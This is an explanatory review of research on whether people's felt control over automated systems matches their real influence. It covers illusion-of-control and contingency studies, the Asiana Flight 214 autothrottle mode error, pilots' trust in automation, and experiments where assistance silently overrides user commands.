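# Whether users' perceived control over AI systems matches actual influence

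## What perceived control and actual influence are, and how each is measured

People steer automated systems with buttons, sliders, settings and, increasingly, typed requests. For example, a pilot sets a target speed on the autopilot, a viewer presses "Not interested" under a video, or a student asks a chat assistant for shorter answers. Perceived control is how far a person believes or feels that their actions determine what the system does. Actual influence is the difference an action or setting makes to the system's output, compared with what would have happened without it.

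Perceived control can exceed actual influence or fall short of it. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, recount an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients who believed they could lower the gas with a dial panicked less, although the dial did nothing. People can also fail to recognize control they have, as when someone abandons a useful setting because it does not work every time. Psychologists have studied overestimates of control for half a century but have paid far less attention to underestimates.

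### Langer's lottery tickets

In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer used the term "illusion of control" for the belief that one influences an outcome more than one does. Her paper reported six studies of games of chance. In the best known, office workers could buy a lottery ticket for $1. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people picked their own card, and the experimenter handed another 26 a card that matched one picked by someone in the first group. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

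Another of the six studies varied how involved people were instead of whether they had a choice. One group learned the three numbers on their ticket over successive days, and the other learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a different lottery with clearly better odds. In the first group, 64% turned down the better odds and kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the second. The first group was also more confident of winning.

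Langer's explanation was that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it has features of skilled activities (choice, involvement, competition, familiarity). *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, a companion paper with Jane Roth, added early success, since people who won at the start of a run of pure guesses credited themselves with more ability. That finding has held up fairly well. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists a 2022 online replication that found the same effect, though it was smaller than the researchers expected.

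The ticket study has held up less well. A resale price is an indirect sign of what somebody believes about the odds, and Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point to two reasons for a high price that don't require any belief in better odds. The choosers may have liked the player on their card, or they may have dreaded the regret of selling a ticket they had picked and then watching it win. Earlier, in 1995, Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber had reported four failed attempts at replication, which *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, brought back to notice. In economics, *Click’n’Roll* describes an experiment that let some subjects take control of how a gamble resolved and found no sign of the illusion.

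Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated how likely they felt they were to win on a nine-point scale. The choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. In a later experiment, participants could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents. Choosing made people feel more likely to win when it actually improved their chances, but rarely otherwise.

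Where a gap did appear, Klusowski and colleagues traced it to beliefs that people held before they chose. Suppose some people think the middle one of three identical tickets is lucky. If they can choose, they take it and rate it highly. If they are given a ticket at random, most get a different one and rate it lower. Choosers then look more confident on average, although choosing did not make them more confident. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people, who estimated the chance that a $1 prize lay in each of three boxes. Participants were told that the chances were equal, so the correct answer was a third for each. Estimates were unequal for 22.0% of those who had chosen a box, 22.2% of those who had received one at random, and 20.7% of those who gave their estimates beforehand. Belief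 in fate and horoscopes predicted the error, but choosing a box did not.

Clark and Wohl reply that this is not so far from Langer's own view. They argue that real lottery players pick birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and choice lets them act on that belief. That seems fair, and the newer experiments tested only choice, so they don't challenge Langer's result on involvement. But they do count against the idea that any button or menu makes people believe they are in control just by being there.

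### Contingency

A lottery ticket is a single event. Someone who uses a feed or an assistant acts, sees a result, and acts again, many times over, and can learn from the pattern. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, supplied the usual yardstick for what there is to learn. Control exists, they argued, when the probability of an outcome after one response differs from its probability after another, and the size of the difference measures the amount of control. For an action that a person either takes or does not take, the formula is

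ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The vertical bar means "given". Psychologists call this quantity the contingency. It is 1 when the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it, 0 when the action makes no difference, and negative when the action makes the outcome less likely.

In a hypothetical example, a woman who wants guitar videos in her feed asks for them on 100 days and does not ask on 100 other days.

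| | Guitar videos appear | No guitar videos | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days she asks | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Days she does not ask | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |

She sees her request succeed 80% of the time and may well conclude that she controls the feed. But guitar videos also appear on half of the days when she doesn't ask for them, so ΔP = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If the two sets of days are otherwise alike, about 50 of her 80 successes would have happened without a request.

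Suppose she instead wants lute videos, a rarer taste. They appear on 25 of 100 days when she asks and on 5 of 100 when she does not. ΔP is 0.20, not far below the guitar figure, and her request makes lute videos five times as common. She might still reasonably call the feature useless, because her request fails three times out of four.

Jenkins and Ward tested whether people judge control by ΔP or by the rate of success. Their subjects were 50 college graduates who worked for AT&T. Half worked through five problems of 60 trials each, pressing one of two buttons on each trial and seeing which of two outcomes lit up. The other half watched a duplicate display. Everyone then rated control from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). In this and two further experiments, the ratings rose with the number of successful trials and were unrelated to the actual contingency.

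Later researchers have judged people's accuracy more favorably. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports that people tend to notice real contingencies and track their strength. They err most consistently when the true contingency is zero, which they tend to rate as positive. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review two factors that make this error worse. The first is an outcome that is frequent regardless of what people do. People credit a useless action far more when the desired result occurs 75% of the time than when it occurs 25% of the time. The second is acting often. Someone who acts at every opportunity never sees what happens without the action, and so has data for only half of the table above.

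Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants gave a worthless drug to fictitious patients, a fixed share of whom recovered regardless. When the drug had no side effects, participants gave it more often, and they ended up more convinced that it worked. In a separate experiment, some participants decided which patients got the drug while others merely watched the same sequence of doses and recoveries. The two groups came away with similarly strong beliefs in the drug, so what mattered was the evidence and not the pride of having acted. The remedy is dull but effective. Participants whom the experimenters told to act on about half of the trials, and to compare, judged zero contingencies accurately. (The same review suggests that depressed people judge control more accurately because they act less. That supposed accuracy may need no explaining, since Dev, Moore and colleagues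 (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, found that it is not robust to replication.)

Most of this research tested people who had no control, so they could only err by overestimating it. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) also tested people who did have control. Participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the experimenters set the probability that a click would work. According to *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016), people overestimated their control when the click worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it at 85%, and got it right at 100%. On this account, the errors arise because people estimate control imperfectly and guess too close to the middle of the range, not because they have a special desire for control.

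This is the most direct evidence for the second mistake, but other researchers have questioned the data in several of Gino's papers. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in joint work, Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files for this paper. Moore adds that a direct replication of the second of its three studies largely reproduced the results. The pattern is probably real, but the original figures deserve less weight than they otherwise would.

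### Measuring what people believe

The most common tool is a rating scale like the one Jenkins and Ward used. It is cheap and produces a number that researchers can compare with ΔP. But the answers depend on how the question is worded, because "How much control did you have?" can refer to primary control, meaning direct power over the task, or secondary control, which covers things like reading one's luck and going along with it. In *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, people whose success rate climbed over time scored highest on questions about primary control, but not on questions about secondary control.

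Interviews show what people think a control does, which a numerical score cannot. The think-aloud method is similar, but people voice their thoughts as they act. Clark and Wohl describe its use with experienced gamblers at a real slot machine in a laboratory, where researchers classed most of the thoughts they heard as irrational or erroneous. This classification is the method's weakness, because a gambler who tells the machine to pay up does not necessarily believe that it listens.

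Sense-of-agency tasks measure something more immediate, the feeling of causing an action and, through it, its effects. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, had 48 people move a hand in a circle, out of sight, while a dot circled on a screen. On half of the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants said they were in control on 88% of the trials where they were and on 36% of those where they were not. The false claims came mostly when the replayed movement resembled the participant's own. Adding a general bias towards claiming control to a statistical model based on resemblance did not improve its predictions of the errors. Participants were relying on evidence that was sometimes misleading. Each movement lasted only two seconds, and such tasks cannot easily be used to study settings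 where effects take days to appear.

### Measuring what the control does

Jenkins and Ward knew the true contingency because they had punched it into a paper tape. As *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out, the true contingency is almost never known outside the laboratory. A feed's contingencies are in a company's software. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), which tested a slider that did not do what its label said, observes that platforms seldom document what their controls do or give users an easy way to check.

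A user who asks her feed for more guitar videos cannot tell from her own records whether the request worked. She may ask on days when she has already been watching guitarists, and the feed would have responded to the watching alone. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who uses the control, or on which days, and compare the outputs, so any difference beyond chance comes from the control. The result is an average, though, so a setting that works well for half of its users and not at all for the rest will look like one that works moderately for everyone.

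A sock-puppet audit tests a platform with accounts that researchers run by script. Two accounts behave identically except that one, for example, presses "Not interested", and the researchers count what each then receives. The researchers need neither the company's permission nor real users. But a scripted account has no friends, no history and unnaturally regular habits, so the platform may treat it differently from a real person's account.

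Engineers with access to a system's internals can switch off parts of it and see how the output changes. This can show which component responds to a setting, but few outsiders get such access. Parts also interact, so when engineers remove one, another may take over its function and make the first look less important than it was.

### Trust, and five questions to ask of a control

Trust is different from perceived control. It is the expectation that a system will do its job well, whether or not the user is involved, so a passenger can trust an autopilot completely while having no control over it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Even a pilot with full control of an autopilot can trust it too much.

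ΔP gives the strength of one effect on one outcome. To judge a control in a cockpit, a feed or a chat assistant, one needs to know rather more:

1. Does the output change when somebody uses the control? If it does not, any control the person feels is an illusion.
2. By how much does it change, compared with the request? Someone who asks for no more diet videos and gets a tenth fewer has some influence, but nothing like what she asked for.
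3. What else changes? A side effect is a change that the user did not ask for and that comes with the one requested, as when a request for shorter answers also removes the warnings from them.
4. Does the change last? A feed may respond for an afternoon and drift back within the week.
5. Can something override it? The user's own viewing habits may outweigh a stated preference, and a company's rule or an automatic protection may cancel a command without the person noticing.

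## Asiana Flight 214 and operators' trust in automation

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot had set a target speed of 137 knots for the landing and believed the aircraft would hold it. But five seconds before setting it, he had unknowingly put the system that controls engine power into a state in which the target speed had no effect on the engines.

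Two automatic systems do much of the flying on a 777. The autopilot moves the control surfaces that raise and lower the nose, and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which set engine power. Either can control speed, since an aircraft slows down when its nose rises or its power drops. Which one does so depends on the automation's mode, which determines what the automation controls and how it responds to input. Pilots select some modes with a button, but others come on because of something else the pilots did.

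### The approach

*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) official report on the accident. A case study by Albright reprints long passages of the report, including a record of the last minutes timed to fractions of a second.

The captain flying the plane was experienced but still learning the 777. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), he had 9,684 flight hours but only 33.5 with instructors in this type of aircraft. The captain beside him knew the 777 well but was instructing for the first time, and a relief first officer watched from a third seat. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally marks the correct slope down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye.

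About 14 miles out, air traffic control told the crew to keep to 180 knots until five miles from the airport. The autopilot was in flight level change mode, which controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. When the pilot dialed in the lower speed, the nose came up and the descent slowed from about 900 feet a minute to 300. At five miles, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high, and the crew still had to slow it down.

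The pilot then set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. Less than a minute later, apparently wanting to descend faster, he selected flight level change again. That mode takes the aircraft towards the altitude the crew has set, which was now above them, so the nose rose and the thrust levers began to move forward for a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle.

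In flight level change, overriding the autothrottle by hand puts it into a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle's motors lose power, and the levers stay wherever the pilot leaves them. HOLD appeared on the display in front of each pilot, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
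| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | Pilot selects flight level change; nose and power begin to rise |
| 81–77 | 1,500 | 169 | He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers to idle; autothrottle enters HOLD |
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | He sets the target speed to 137 |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed and height look about right, but the engines are idling |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | Lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is far too low |
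| 11 | 124 | 114 | A caution alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Lowest speed of the approach |

The crew nearly undid the mistake by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which draws guidance bars on his display. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both off and then turning the instructor's back on. The instructor remembered doing this, but the flight recorder shows that he switched off only the trainee's.

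### What the crew believed

In interviews after the crash, the trainee captain said that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed as long as it was on. He thought that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle would take over again when the pilot let go. He also counted on a second safeguard, which pilots call "wakeup". Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that this feature engages the autothrottle automatically when speed stays a set amount below the reference landing speed for one second. On this flight the threshold would have been 124 knots. Informa Markets points out the oddity that wakeup works on a 777 when the pilot has disconnected the autothrottle completely, but not when it is still connected and in HOLD.

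The pilot misjudged the effects of two of his own actions. He believed that his 137-knot setting controlled engine power, but it had no effect on it. He also believed that pulling back the thrust levers was a temporary correction, but it had ended automatic speed control.

These beliefs affected where the pilots looked. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes NTSB investigator William Bramble, who put the delay in detecting the low speed at about 17 seconds for the instructor and at least 24 for the trainee. Bramble said that people monitor automated values less as their manual work increases, and both men were busy. When the instructor saw 120 knots at about 200 feet, he thought the autothrottle might not be working. He added power roughly ten seconds later. Investigators attributed this delay partly to surprise and partly to confusion over roles, as each man believed it was up to the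 other to abandon the landing.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB lists four things under probable cause, and all of them are things the crew did or failed to do:

- They mismanaged the descent.
- The pilot unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control.
- They did not monitor airspeed adequately.
- They were slow to abandon the landing after they knew they were too low and too slow.

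Several factors contributed to the crash. The autothrottle and autopilot were complex, and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. The pilots also communicated about the automation in nonstandard ways, the trainee was poorly prepared for visual approaches, the instructor supervised weakly, and the crew was fatigued.

Read alone, the probable cause suggests that four human failures caused the crash. The second is an odd failure, though, because the pilot was trying to stop an unwanted climb and succeeded.

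### Mode errors

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode of a device but is carried out in another. The chapter treats this as a joint breakdown, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that gives the same input different meanings in different modes. "This is an old story," David Woods, an engineering professor at Ohio State University, told Claims Journal (2014) after the Asiana investigation. Woods also linked confusion over automation to the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines 737 near Amsterdam, which killed nine people.

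Woods had studied the problem two decades earlier with Nadine Sarter. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) first surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, and pilots with a story to tell were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages are less useful than the incidents the pilots described. Pilots gave 28 reports of modes that changed without a command. Most often, a pilot had set a rate of climb or descent, the speed had gone outside the permitted range, and the automation had switched to a mode that protected speed and dropped the requested rate.

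In the second study, 20 pilots flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control. During the flight, the researchers gave the pilots tasks and questions to test whether they knew what the automation was doing and would do next.

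One question was about aborting a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle first, because below 64 knots it drives the levers towards takeoff power and will move them forward again if the pilot pulls them back and lets go. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. When the researchers asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the sixteen realized what they had missed. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting it was simply standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

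Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them, so the same pull has opposite results on either side of a speed that the aircraft passes within seconds. The Asiana pilot expected the levers to move again once he released them, which would have been correct for a 737 at the start of its takeoff run.

Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots also at some point entered a new target but failed to engage the mode that would act on it. In most of these cases, no mode was engaged at all, so the aircraft did not respond even though the pilot had made every entry correctly. Experience clearly helped here, though it helped much less with the aborted takeoff.

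The pilots were competent. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing a route or entering a holding pattern, and the failures came in rarer situations. Describing an aborted takeoff in a simulator is easier to get wrong than doing one, and some pilots argued afterwards that they would have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. The researchers also asked their questions in quiet moments and told the pilots not to hurry, so the study may understate how often pilots would lose track on a busy approach.

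Practice in normal flying may strengthen a wrong belief. The Asiana autothrottle had been in HOLD earlier in the same descent, but this caused no harm because the pilot later changed the autopilot's mode, which restored speed control. Someone who has seen the autothrottle hold the right speed on many flights has good evidence that it works but almost none about when it doesn't. Jenkins and Ward's subjects made much the same mistake when they judged their control by how often they succeeded.

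### When people rely on a machine

The crew also had to decide, moment by moment, how much to rely on the autothrottle to control speed. John Lee and Neville Moray ran the classic experiments on such decisions, using a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants could operate its pumps and heating by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust. *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992) reports that trust fell when a fault occurred and then recovered gradually, so it reflected the recent past as well as how the plant was running at the time.

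In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), Lee and Moray found that people's use of automation depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in their own manual control. Participants generally used an automatic controller when they trusted it more than themselves, and took over when the reverse was true. A model that combined the two ratings with each person's standing preference for manual or automatic control explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in use, depending on the controller.

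That fits part of the Asiana case. The trainee told investigators that he felt stressed about flying the approach without the radio beam, and he had great faith in the autothrottle. But Lee and Moray's participants knew whether they had chosen manual or automatic control, while the trainee took over engine power for the rest of the flight without knowing it. Comparing his trust with his self-confidence therefore could not have led him to start watching the speed.

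In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined four terms that many later researchers use. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, often after too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without enough regard for the effects on the people left in charge.

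Under this scheme, the crew misused the autothrottle, and the NTSB named reliance on automation as one reason for the poor monitoring. The airline also contributed. Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator on the case, writes that Asiana recommended using as much automation as possible, and that the pilots relied on it "as they were taught".

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and Katrina See argue that trust should have resolution and specificity as well as overall calibration. Trust has resolution when it rises and falls with real differences in what the system can do, and specificity when it attaches to a particular function at a particular time. The Asiana pilot's trust would have been well placed through most of an ordinary flight, but it lacked specificity because he trusted the autothrottle as a whole when he needed to trust it in one mode and not in another. Lee and See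 advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust, partly by showing users how the automation works in a form they can understand.

### Pilot error or bad design?

The case against the crew is strong and does not depend on the details of how the autothrottle worked. The runway was in full view, and lights on the ground and a cockpit display showed that the plane was sinking below the proper path. Cox counts 28 seconds between the speed dropping below 137 knots and someone adding power. If the crew had pushed the thrust levers up to a normal setting at 500 feet, he writes, they would have landed safely. Asiana's rules required them to abandon the landing at 500 feet because the engines were idling and the descent was too fast. Crews often break such rules, and industry figures in the NTSB report show that about 97% of unstable approaches continue to a landing. One of Asiana's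 ground instructors had also warned the trainee's class that the autothrottle might not activate automatically.

That instructor, however, called the behavior an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed it that way. Several other people who should have understood the system did not. In the passages that Albright reprints, a contract instructor who had trained Asiana pilots in the simulator since 2006 says he did not know about the exception until Boeing updated the manual in 2012. Three captains who trained pilots on the line answered investigators correctly, though one had learned the answer only after the crash. A fourth answered incorrectly. In 2010, a test pilot for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, who had 500 hours in the 777, was alarmed to find that a Boeing 787 with essentially the same logic did not maintain speed in HOLD.

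Robert Sumwalt, a Board member and former airline pilot, cited the test pilot in a partial dissent. He argued that misunderstandings of the system were fairly common and that the trainee had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do. He also said that Boeing clarified the 787 manuals after the test pilot's complaint but did nothing for the 777, which is hard to reconcile with the simulator instructor's account of a 2012 update. Christopher Hart, the acting chairman, put more emphasis on the crew's responsibility. "Even in highly automated aircraft, the human must be the boss," he said, according to *'The human must be the boss'*, an article from AOPA, a US pilots' association.

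The display showed the system's state only as the name of a mode, HOLD, and the pilots had to know already that HOLD meant nothing automatic was controlling their speed. According to the accident report, as Lacagnina quotes it, it is unsurprising that they missed the change, because research shows that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones.

According to Cox, Boeing designed HOLD to give pilots more control by letting them adjust power briefly just by moving the levers. On older models, they had to disconnect the autothrottle first. KQED reported that Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor their speed but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it even in HOLD. The NTSB's timeline gives that argument some support. The speed fell through 124 knots, the wakeup threshold, at least 19 seconds before impact, and the investigators found that a go-around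 begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the seawall. If wakeup had worked in HOLD, it would very likely have prevented the crash, although the crew would still have flown a poor approach.

*Perspectives on Human Error* argues that when a system fails, the search for causes tends to stop at the people closest to the failure. The probable cause given for this crash partly fits this pattern, but the investigation went further. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to review how the 777 controls airspeed and to use the results to make such systems more intuitive. It also asked for better training and for work on a warning suited to slow flight near the ground. The design explains how the pilot lost automatic speed control without knowing it, and the crew's monitoring explains why nobody corrected the problem in the next 70 seconds. Blaming only the crew would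 leave in place a design that could mislead another crew in the same way.

### Drivers

Car drivers face a similar problem with far less training. Many cars now combine adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, with lane centering, which steers. One can be on while the other is off, and lane centering can turn off by itself, for instance when the system can't detect the lane markings.

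Alexandra Mueller, Jessica Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface usability*, tested whether people could tell from the dashboard what a Level 2 system was doing. They showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Half were first briefly introduced to the dashboard icons. Most people could tell when the cruise control had adjusted the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead. But most of those without the introduction had trouble recognizing that lane centering was inactive, and many of those with it could not explain why it was inactive.

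The volunteers only had to watch videos and answer questions. On a real road, a driver also has to watch traffic and may glance at the icons only briefly, but can feel the wheel go slack, which a video cannot convey. These differences make the study better evidence about the dashboard than about how often drivers are actually taken by surprise. The car is also several model years old, and newer displays may be clearer.

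## Experiments in which a machine assists a person's actions

On the Asiana flight, a mode error left the pilot's speed setting with no effect on the engines. More often, a machine corrects people's actions but leaves them some influence, as when a phone keyboard replaces a mistyped word. Both then contribute to the result, and the person may not be able to tell their own part from the machine's. Experiments on such systems seem to contradict each other. In some, help makes people feel less in control, while in others it makes them feel more in control even though fewer of their commands have any effect.

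### Steering a dot

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square in a corner of a computer screen as quickly as possible. Each key press turned the dot 10 degrees, clockwise for the right key and counterclockwise for the left. After every trial, the students rated how much control they felt they had over the dot, from 1 to 9.

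The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after a key press. In half of the trials it followed every command. In the other half, the computer helped by ignoring any command that would have turned the dot away from the square when it was already heading within 90 degrees of it. Each student completed 60 trials, with all the combinations of delay and help in random order. The researchers warned them that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape their control, but did not mention the help.

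| Delay | Commands ignored in assisted trials | Effect of help on time taken | Effect of help on control rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster | Higher |

Wen and colleagues calculate that the help reduced the students' actual control by about 42% on average. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect on the dot as it moved to the square. Even at 100 milliseconds, almost a third of the commands did nothing, yet the ratings didn't fall.

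According to the comparator model, a common theory of the sense of agency, the brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with what happens. A mismatch weakens the feeling of control. An ignored command is a mismatch, so on this theory the help should have lowered the ratings. Wen and colleagues argue that people also infer control from the result. If the dot gets into the square quickly, they conclude that they were controlling it. They give the result more weight when the delay is long, because they can't easily tell which key press caused which turn.

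A statistical model of the ratings fits this account. Help was linked to felt control only indirectly, through better performance. Delay was linked to felt control both directly and through performance, so performance wasn't the only factor. Students performed at least as well in assisted trials with a 400-millisecond delay as in unassisted trials with a 100-millisecond delay, but they felt less in control. However, the model can't show that better performance caused the higher ratings, because the researchers measured both without controlling either.

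Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, came closer to isolating the effect of success. Participants steered a dot that responded with a delay around obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. Success depended on the target's colour when the dot arrived, so people had steered almost identically in successes and failures. They reported more control after a success, in line with Jenkins and Ward's results.

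If control means getting the dot where one wants it, Wen's students had more control with the computer's help than without it, because the commands they lost were mistakes. But the help worked only because the computer already had the dot's intended destination. If a student had decided to head for a different corner, the computer would have ignored many of the commands needed to get there.

### How much help is too much

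Wen and colleagues compared help with no help. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount. Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a set percentage, or increased it. If c is the centre of the bar, j is where the joystick alone would have put the cursor and a is the level of automation, then

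cursor position = c + (1 − a)(j − c)

A given movement of the joystick therefore moved the cursor 1 − a times as far as it would have without automation. At 90% automation, people had a tenth of their normal influence. After each trial they rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7. The researchers did not tell them about the automation.

| Automation | Influence of the joystick (manual = 1) | Felt control, compared with manual | Rated performance, compared with manual |
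|---|---|---|---|
| −66% (hinders) | 1.66 | Lower | Lower |
| −33% (hinders) | 1.33 | No reliable difference | Lower |
| 33% | 0.67 | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | 0.34 | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 80% to 90% | 0.20 to 0.10 | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 95% | 0.05 | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | 0 | Lower | Higher |

The joystick had the most influence at −66%, where it also magnified every mistake, and people felt less in control there than with an ordinary joystick. Their ratings at −66% did not differ reliably from their ratings at 100%, where the joystick did nothing. People noticed that they had lost control only after they had lost more than nine tenths of it. The set-up may have delayed this by keeping everyone busy, because the cursor disappeared if a person stopped moving it for more than a second.

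Ueda and colleagues suggest that designers may only need to leave operators a small contribution to preserve their sense of agency. This advice is questionable if the aim is to keep operators ready to take over, because someone who has a tenth of the influence but feels fully in control has little reason to check what the machine is doing.

### An autopilot that takes over step by step

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports a flight simulator experiment in which participants' sense of control fell steadily as automation increased. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise watched their aircraft follow a route until another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. In one block of trials, the participant did all three.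 In the other blocks, the computer chose the heading, chose and entered it, or did everything while the participant watched.

At the end of each block, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The ratings dropped with every step that the computer took over, so in this experiment perceived control tracked actual influence. The participants almost certainly noticed the help, since they did each of those steps by hand in another block.

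The question also differed from Wen's. Someone who only approves the computer's heading may reasonably take little credit for the manoeuvre and still feel that she controls the aircraft.

### Measuring agency by judgements of time

Berberian and colleagues also measured participants' sense of agency indirectly. After each trial, participants estimated the time between engaging the command and seeing a message showing whether the conflict was over. The method relies on an effect called intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras reported in 2002. When people press a button and hear a tone soon afterwards, they judge the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were. When something else moves their finger, the effect usually disappears or reverses. Many researchers have therefore taken a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense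 of agency.

*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to measure binding. In one, people watch a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds, and report where the hand was when they pressed a button or heard a tone. Researchers compare these reports with those from trials that had only a press or only a tone. In the paper's data, a press seemed 7 milliseconds later when a tone followed it, and the tone seemed 36 milliseconds earlier when a press had caused it, for a total binding of 43 milliseconds. The other way is to ask people how long the interval between the press and the tone was. This is less robust, but it leaves their eyes free for the task.

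In the flight simulator, participants estimated longer delays as automation increased, which Berberian and colleagues interpreted as a falling sense of agency. Longer estimates were strongly associated with lower ratings of control, with an average correlation of −0.84. At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, automation did not reliably affect the estimates.

Coyle and colleagues used time estimates to study computer assistance with moving a mouse pointer. Twenty-four people chose one of two targets on a screen, clicked on it, and heard a beep after a short interval. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearest target, with its strength set to zero, mild, medium or high. At the highest setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

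People underestimated the interval before the beep by an average of 17 milliseconds with no help and 16 with mild help. They overestimated it by an average of 10 milliseconds with medium help and 5 with high help. Only the change from mild to medium help was statistically reliable. Coyle and colleagues conclude that a computer can help up to a point without weakening the sense of agency. That resembles Ueda's plateau, but the differences are small compared with the variation between people (standard deviations of 70 to 86 milliseconds), and nobody asked the participants how much control they felt.

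The conclusion also depends on whether binding measures agency, and another of Coyle's experiments gives some reason to doubt that it does. People produced a beep by either pressing a key or tapping their own forearm, and the beep came 250 milliseconds later in both cases. Binding was 109 milliseconds for the arm and 43 for the key. Coyle and colleagues interpreted this as a stronger sense of agency with the arm, which may be right, but tapping the arm had no more influence on the beep than pressing the key.

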